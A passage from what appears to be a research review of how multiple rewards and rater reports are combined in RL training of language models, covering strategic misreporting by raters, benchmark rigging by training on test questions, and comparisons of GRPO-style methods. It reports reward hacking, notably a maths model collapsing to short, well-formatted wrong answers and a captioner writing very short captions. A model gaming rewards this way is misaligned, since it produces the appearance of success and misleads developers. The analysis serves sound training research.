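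Under per-reward normalisation, a rater gains nothing by multiplying all their scores by 100, but can still gain by changing the relative spacing of the scores. If a rater's honest scores for a group of eight responses are evenly spaced, their favourite is 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. Scoring the favourite 1 and everything else 0 raises this to $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, the highest possible value in a group of eight. A rater who mainly wants the favourite to beat one rival can do better by giving the favourite 1, the rival −1 and the other six 0. The favourite then leads the rival by 4 standard deviations, compared with 3.02 when everything but the favourite gets 0, and 0.44 when the scores are honest and the rival is in second place. However, the rater loses any say over the order of the other six.

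Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for two other ways of normalising, which set either the maximum or the total of each group's rewards to 1. The model in their analysis maximises the sum of the rewards minus a penalty for departing from its starting point. If a group's rewards are all above zero and not all equal, the group can always gain by understating its reward for the answer it likes least, without knowing what anyone else reports. If its lowest reward is already zero, the group can still gain by misreporting under a condition that Sun and colleagues argue is very likely to hold.

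Under the Borda count, the first rater can't raise A, which they already rank first, but can move B from second place to last. This also gives C and D one extra point each. The tactic works even when raters compare only two answers at a time, because a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count. In the earlier example with five raters, three rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B leads A by 7 points to 6. If two of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, A wins with 6 points to 5 for B and 4 for C.

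Under the minimum, any rater can veto a behaviour by giving it a low score. The false report in the table doesn't change the medians because the first rater's scores for A and B were already on the side of each median that the rater wanted to move it towards. Other false reports can change the result. Suppose three raters give A 6, 8 and 3, and give B 5, 7 and 9. The medians are 6 and 7, so B leads. If the first rater reports 10 for A and 0 for B, A's median rises to 8 and A leads. The first rater's 6 was the middle score for A, so raising it raised the median, but only to the next score, 8.

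A strict priority order is strategyproof when it picks a single best answer, but only because the first source is a dictator. The chosen answer is always one that the first source scores highest, and the second source's scores only break ties, so neither source can gain by misreporting.

### Strategic labellers in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with $k$ labellers who each compare $n$ pairs of answers. A labeller's true reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and a strategic labeller compares answers as if their reward had different weights. The goal is to maximise *social welfare*, the average of the labellers' true rewards.

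One of their examples has two labellers and two features, which could be detail and friendliness. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while B has 0.75 of detail and no friendliness. The first labeller values only detail and the second only friendliness. With honest reports, the total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model learns to give A, which is worth 0.5 to the first labeller. If the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75. The model then learns to give B, which is worth 0.75 to that labeller. A similar false report works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the least satisfied labeller.

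Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can do much more damage than this under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that adds up cautious estimates of the labellers' rewards. In a simplified version of their example, nine labellers value A at 1 and B at 0, while a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If labellers can report rewards of up to 10, the tenth can report 10 for B, which then beats A by 10 to 9. The tenth labeller gains 0.01, and the total true reward falls from 9 to 0.01. This works only because the honest labellers' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference anyone can report. If all nine valued A at 10, one labeller could not outweigh them.

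They then use Gibbard's results to show that strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose each of $k$ labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all of them value the same second choice at just under 1. The second choice gives a total reward of nearly $k$, while a dictator's favourite gives only about 1, even if the dictator is chosen at random. A rule that allows only two fixed answers will usually leave out the shared second choice, which could be any of a large number of answers. In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten labellers, and more data doesn't help.

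### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions and accepting a method that is only approximately strategyproof. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates), has three steps.

1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights from that labeller's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across the labellers.
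3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case result, allowing for every median that the margins of error permit.

The main assumption is that training can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. Suppose five labellers give formality weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so the model learns to be as formal as possible. The first labeller would prefer it to be as informal as possible, but reporting −100 instead of −2 wouldn't help, because the median would still be 1.

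If the method had the exact reported weights, nobody could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them, an error can change the sign of a median, and a labeller may be able to exploit this. The possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, but only if each labeller's comparisons cover everything the model might learn to do, including behaviour that only a false report would produce.

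The independence assumption often fails for language models. For example, solving a hard problem usually takes more words, so a model can't maximise correctness and brevity separately. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the method approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, but their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens if labellers' weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. In the earlier college-admissions chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth +3.2 units on average but −1 to the median user, however many users take part, so this method would also teach the chatbot to leave it out.

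### Charging for influence

Sun and colleagues use payments to give groups a reason to report honestly. In their model, each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and a platform trains a language model to maximise the total reported reward minus the usual penalty. A group can also overstate its size, which is like adding sympathetic judges to a panel. After training, each group pays the amount by which its participation reduced the total for everyone else, with the penalty included. This payment rule adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which is standard in auction theory.

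Suppose the platform can produce model X or model Y, with no penalty for either. The first group values X at 6 and Y at 2, and the second values X at 3 and Y at 5. With honest reports, X wins by 9 to 7. The second group pays nothing, because the first group would have had X anyway, so it ends up with 3. If the second group claims to value Y at 8, Y wins by 10 to 9. The second group now gets 5 but must pay the 4 that the first group lost, which leaves it with only 1.

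In general, a group's reward minus its payment equals the total for all groups, including its own true reward, minus an amount its report can't affect. The group therefore does best by reporting honestly, because the platform then maximises the true total. For common penalties, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, any other payment scheme that makes honesty optimal can differ only by a charge that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the rewards the platform uses are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward model.

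Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how well the others would have done without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less compute. Comparing the final model with versions saved during training needs almost no extra compute, but no longer guarantees that honest reporting is each group's best strategy. Stopping each extra run early keeps the guarantee, but the platform may have to pay some groups. The scheme also requires the objective to be a sum, so it doesn't work for a rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward.

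The researchers illustrated the scheme with Llama-2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. In another, one wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high general quality. The researchers trained a model on each reward, made a set of blends by averaging the models' parameters, and chose the blend with the best total for the reported preferences. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by mixing the reverse of the other group's reward into its own. With payments, honest reporting was best in every case. The theory already guarantees that honest reporting is best with payments when the platform chooses the best option from a fixed set, so the experiment mainly confirms that groups can gain from false reports when there are no payments.

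A scheme like this could suit a few organisations that share the cost of a model. It suits raters less well, because they expect to be paid rather than charged. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical. Rawat points to older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that pay people in a way that encourages honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against.

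### Limiting what one group can gain

In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that allows some manipulation but limits its effect. For each answer, the method finds the share of raters who prefer it to its strongest rival. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to that share. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. RLHF without a penalty and Nash Learning from Human Feedback would give A every time.

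With the five raters from the Borda example, A's share is 0.6, B's is 0.4, and C's is 0 because every rater prefers B to C. If two of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, which helped A under the Borda count, C's share rises to 0.4 and A's probability falls from 60% to 43%.

Kim and colleagues prove that if a share $w$ of raters has the same favourite answer, no false report by that group can raise the answer's probability above $(1+w)/2$. The limit is 60% for a group of 20% and still 50.5% for a group of 1%, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. A tighter version prevents any group of up to half the raters from raising its favourite above 50%, as long as no more than half of all raters prefer that answer to its strongest rival. Kim and colleagues stress that these limits do not make the method strategyproof. The theorem assumes that the other groups' reports stay fixed, and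 it limits the final probability without removing the incentive to lie. RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit, so a group that is only part of the population can sometimes raise its favourite's probability to 100%.

Kim and colleagues measured manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each trial, they sampled 100,000 comparisons and let one group of raters with the same favourite change its rankings to help that film. On average, this raised the film's probability by 5.5 percentage points under RLHF, 1.7 under Nash learning and 0.09 under a nearly proportional version of their method. But proportional representation gives less weight to films with broad support. Films chosen by the fully proportional version beat a random film 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for RLHF. They also trained a small language model with the method but did not test manipulation on it.

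### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards that rank AI models on many tasks. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, so a developer who secretly trains a model on a task's test questions is like someone who bribes a voter to move one candidate up. For each model on two leaderboards, they calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place. One leaderboard covers 22 models and the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, and the other covers 4,507 models and the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median number of tasks.

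| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is easy to manipulate on MMLU because a developer can target the subjects on which the model scores worst, where it can gain the most. A mean win rate, which ranks models as the Borda count does, requires the model to overtake its rivals on most tasks. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to manipulate under this rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both leaderboards with standard optimisation software.

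The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score there and changes nothing else, which makes cheating look easier. The medians also describe typical models rather than those with a realistic chance of winning. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place by training on at most five tasks under the mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority was the hardest of these rules to exploit with a few tasks.

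Like the developer, a model in training can exploit whichever sources are easiest to satisfy. A dishonest rater, unlike the developer, can lower a rival's score. This is why the Borda count resists cheating on leaderboards but fails when a rater moves the favourite's main rival to last place.

Resistance to cheating is only one consideration in choosing a rule. HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU scores, originally used mean win rates because its tasks have different scales. Its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, uses mean scores instead, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included.

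## Whether the combining rule explains the reported gains

Most published comparisons of combining rules are between complete training recipes. If GDPO beats summed-reward GRPO, the cause may be per-reward normalisation, something else that changed along with it, or something the experimenters didn't control.

- *Batch-wide renormalisation.* GDPO rescales the advantages across the batch after adding the rewards, and GRPO does not. Suppose that in three quarters of the groups, the answers tie on every reward. The remaining quarter then gets advantages about twice as large under GDPO as under GRPO, and the difference grows as ties become more common.
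- *Effective learning rate.* Larger advantages act much like a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the model. Without the batch step, adding five uncorrelated normalised rewards gives advantages about $\sqrt5$, or 2.2, times as large as GRPO's. Common optimisers cancel part of a uniform change in size, but not a change in how much one prompt counts relative to another.
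- *Weights.* Experimenters often tune a new method's settings and leave the baseline at equal weights. Equal weights also mean different things under the two rules, since they apply to points in a plain sum and to standard deviations after normalisation.
- *Few runs.* Two runs of the same recipe can end several points apart, and many papers report one run of each.
- *Small models.* Most experiments use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For a single right-or-wrong reward, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports that at 7 billion parameters the usual ways of normalising were statistically indistinguishable.
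- *Evaluation on the trained rewards.* A higher score on the training rewards shows that the optimisation worked, but the answers may be no better.

Changing the size of the updates may be enough to produce gains like those that papers credit to the combining rule. *CorrGRPO* keeps GRPO's trade-offs within a group and changes only the size of the group's advantages. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems with seven rewards, from valid syntax to running speed. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

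| Parameters | Before training | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GRPO and GDPO perform almost equally on the three smaller models, and CorrGRPO beats both at every size. The largest weight in this experiment was 0.6, on a yes-or-no reward, so no weighted reward had a standard deviation above about 0.3. If the rewards are positively correlated, as valid syntax and passing tests should be, CorrGRPO's advantages are then at most about 0.3 times GRPO's. The natural control is GRPO with a lower learning rate, which the main comparison doesn't include. The comparison also omits Dr. GRPO, which would be another control because CorrGRPO's advantage is Dr. GRPO's divided by a number that depends only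 on the correlations.

### Sound rewards, short wrong answers

A model can learn the wrong behaviour even if none of its rewards is faulty. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems, with eight responses per problem and three rewards. Each reward ranged from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 1. The first was for a correct final answer. The second was for responses made up only of a block of reasoning followed by a block with the answer. The third was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

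Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because format and length together gained 0.70. Short, well-formatted wrong answers soon dominated the groups, which left few correct answers to reinforce. Yuan, Fan and colleagues call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*. They argue that fixed weights hide the difference between, for example, an answer that is only correct and one that is only well formatted, and that training then drifts towards whichever reward is easiest to earn.

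The weights can explain the result without any such loss of information. The length reward gave no extra credit for very short responses, but a response that was cut off lost its format and length rewards and usually had no final answer to check. Suppose each reward is worth 1 and that, on a hard problem, careful reasoning finishes in time 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases. Its expected total is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5. A quick guess that always finishes and is right 5% of the time has an expected total of 2.05, so equal weights favour guessing. Careful reasoning would score higher if correctness had more than 3.2 times the weight of each other reward. It would also score higher if the other two rewards were gated on correctness, with an expected total of 0.9 against 0.15 for guessing.

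The training succeeded by its own objective. The model trained with equally weighted rewards averaged 75.4 across the three tests, while the model trained with the researchers' remedy averaged 66.8.

The remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each reward $i$ it computes a priority

$$U_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

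where $\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$ is always positive, $\mu_i$ is the reward's recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's spread and $\Delta_i$ its latest change. The three factors are large for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot, or has stopped improving. AMRP then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1. With the settings for mathematics ($k_s = k_p = 5$, $\lambda = 1$), yes-or-no rewards averaging 0.25 for accuracy and 0.9 for format and length, and no recent change, the weights are 2.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

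The next table gives average percentages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted double | 45.9 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| PPO with AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 |

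With equal weights, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised accuracy by 15 points, one of the largest differences in favour of per-reward normalisation. But PPO with the plain sum did slightly better than GDPO, so a fixed sum alone does not cause the collapse. The model trained with PPO also learned the format less well, and may simply have stayed closer to the starting model.

AMRP's advantage over fixed weights is hard to interpret because the fixed weights were all close to equal. The strongest fixed weighting in the comparison gave accuracy twice the weight of each other reward, and that alone recovered 8 points. In the worked example, AMRP gives accuracy sixteen times the weight. A fixed run at a similar ratio would show whether the gain comes from adapting the weights or only from giving accuracy more weight. Adapting the weights was not enough on its own, since an older method that raises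 the weights of low-scoring rewards reached only 43.5%.

Each figure comes from a single run. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more correct solution raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers varied AMRP's settings, AIME accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 33.3% and average accuracy from 54.5% to 60.7%. The default was the best setting they tried, and the worst scored below the untrained model.

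The collapse also depended on the model. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6%. On questions that required cited evidence, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.4 for correctness and 81.0 for citations with equal weights, and 65.7 and 85.4 with AMRP. In one failure, the answer in the evidence was Rob Davies, and the model cited that evidence but wrote about the Department of Trade and Industry instead. On open-ended requests, the gain was only about half a point, as scored by the same reward model that had supplied the training rewards.

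Models don't always learn format first. In a tool-calling experiment with equal reward weights, *SAW* (2026) found that correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. A developer therefore can't tell from a reward's name whether it will keep the model from learning the others.

### Four failed runs against a gated baseline

Per-reward normalisation can fail too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) returns to the search agent trained on five rewards, which covered the match with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundant searches and the number of actions. The agent had exploited a plain sum of these rewards until Verma gated the reward on correctness. Verma then tried normalising the rewards separately, in four runs.

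| Run | Variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five rewards, normalised separately | Failed, with no best score measured |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or unstable |
| G3 | Gated rewards for search strategy | Out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| G4 | Rewards for marginal usefulness, within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

The gated baseline learned, and Verma evaluated it at steps 250, 500 and 750. Verma blames the correlation between the rewards, which supposedly makes the separate signals cancel. This can't be the whole explanation, because positively correlated rewards reinforce each other when added. Rewards cancel only when they move in opposite directions. If good answers take more searching, the penalties for cost and extra actions oppose correctness. Normalisation gives each penalty as much spread as correctness. With equal weights,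 an answer that scores one standard deviation above average on correctness and grounding, and one below average on each of the three penalties, gets a total of −1.

The four runs are not the clean negative result that Verma describes. One crashed, one ran out of memory and one has no recorded score. Only G4 is close to a completed test, and it changed the rewards as well as the normalisation. The baseline also used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of a model's output. In the failing runs, the number of search steps became erratic about fifteen training steps before the reward fell. Excessively large updates could cause this as easily as a bad trade-off between rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that some GDPO runs failed without the batch step.

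Even the baseline's accuracy is uncertain. It scored 66.7% on the TriviaQA question set when Verma tested about 36 questions, but 44.0% in one test of 500 and 55.6% in another. The runs cover only one task and a model with 4 billion parameters, and Verma accepts that normalising each reward separately might work where the rewards are uncorrelated. The runs give reason to doubt that per-reward normalisation can replace a gate, but they don't show why it failed.

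### Captions and images

The largest reported failure of the plain sum outside mathematics is in *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images. The rewards measured the share of a caption's statements that were true and referred to something visible, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it was written. The writing reward counted only if the caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. The table gives scores on DCScore (accuracy and completeness), CaptionQA (usefulness for answering questions) and CapArena (head-to-head comparisons).

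| | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| GDPO, no lower length limit | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |

Summed-reward GRPO left the model worse than before training on all three benchmarks, which were separate from the training rewards. The gap between it and GDPO is much too large to be evaluation noise. However, the combining rule may not explain the whole gap, because removing GDPO also removed the batch-wide renormalisation. Both rules also weighted the rewards equally, so the comparison doesn't show whether different weights would have narrowed the gap.

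The last row shows how much the definition of one reward can matter. This run still uses GDPO, but captions of any length up to three times the reference earn the writing reward. The model then wrote very short captions, which made it easy to avoid false statements. Restoring the lower limit on length while keeping the upper one raised DCScore from 39.4 to 54.0. That gain is about as large as the one from replacing the summed rule with GDPO.

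The two rules performed about equally in image generation. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with one reward for general appeal and another from a checklist of whether the image matched the prompt. Both rewards had a weight of 1, and neither rule included a batch-wide step, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for captions. On 1,000 new prompts, a Gemini judge preferred the images from per-reward normalisation 51.3% of the time. That is 1.3 points above an even split, which is less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for that many prompts.

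The summed rule won 57.2% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the prompt, and per-reward normalisation won 51.4% on appearance. A likely reason is that the checklist varied more within a group, so it counted for more in the raw sum. Neither result shows that one rule is better in general, because a developer could shift the balance under either rule by changing the weights. The faithfulness figure is also rough, because Ban, Xie and colleagues extracted it by keyword from the judge's written reasons, which left 30% to 40% of the judgements unclassified.

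Another version normalised each checklist question separately. It lost to the plain sum by 46.1% to 53.9% and also did worse on faithfulness. Its advantage values grow with the number of questions, so prompts with long checklists had more influence. Splitting a reward more finely before normalising evidently doesn't always improve the signal.

### Where the plain sum did as well

Results can differ between models even on the same task with the same rewards. In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to use stored notes about a user. Each prompt included some notes that should determine the answer, some that should only support it, and some that the model should ignore. Nine rewards covered the combinations of intended and actual use. The table gives the percentage of answers that used every note as intended, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

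| | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 ± 0.8 | 57.9 ± 0.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 65.4 ± 0.8 | 63.8 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.6 ± 1.3 | 67.5 ± 1.4 |

GDPO is clearly ahead on the first model, behind on the second and level on the third. The untrained models have standard deviations similar to those of the trained models, so the reported deviations probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model rather than repeated training. Cao and colleagues did check the Qwen3-8B results with a second judge, which ranked the training methods in the same order on this measure.

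Their own method keeps per-reward normalisation but applies each reward's advantage to the words that the relevant notes influenced. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.9% to 67.9%, a larger gain than GDPO's over GRPO. How an algorithm distributes credit within an answer can therefore matter more than how it combines the rewards.

### Which findings recur

Several teams have found that a reward that is easy to earn or varies widely can displace the behaviour the developer wanted. This happened with rewards for readability in MO-GRPO's translation tests, length in GDPO's mathematics runs, format in the experiments by Yuan, Fan and colleagues, and search behaviour in Verma's agent. Giving the main reward more protection also helped repeatedly, whether through a gate, PAPO's limit on conflicting rewards or a larger weight.

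The evidence that per-reward normalisation improves on a sum is less consistent. Normalisation helped most where summed-reward GRPO collapsed. Elsewhere, the difference was usually a few points, and sometimes the sum did better. Other claims each depend on a single paper, including the benefit of AMRP's changing weights, CorrGRPO's lead over GDPO and the size of the failure in captioning. Verma's claim that correlated rewards make per-reward normalisation fail has even less support. WAS-PO, which corrects for correlation, did not improve accuracy on new prompts.

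### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive comparison would train the same model on the same prompts and rewards under four rules: a sum without division, summed-reward GRPO, per-reward normalisation within the group, and a sum with fixed scales measured before training. Each rule would run with and without a gate on the main reward. The experimenters would rescale every rule's advantages to the same root-mean-square size in each batch. They would then compare the models both after equal numbers of steps and at equal distances from the starting model.

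Each rule would also get the same number of attempts to find good weights, using problems kept out of the final test. If scores from repeated runs of one rule have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per rule give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. The experimenters should report each rule's average score and, separately, how often its runs collapse, because a single collapse can produce most of a difference in averages.

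The final test would measure the intended behaviour, not the training rewards. In mathematics, it could measure accuracy on new problems with a looser token limit, and in captioning, how well people can answer questions about an image from its caption alone. If the fixed-scale sum did as well as per-reward normalisation, the benefit would come from better weighting of the rewards. If the rules gave different results at their usual update sizes but not at matched ones, the effective learning rate would be the cause. If per-reward normalisation still did better under both controls, that would be good evidence for normalising within each group.
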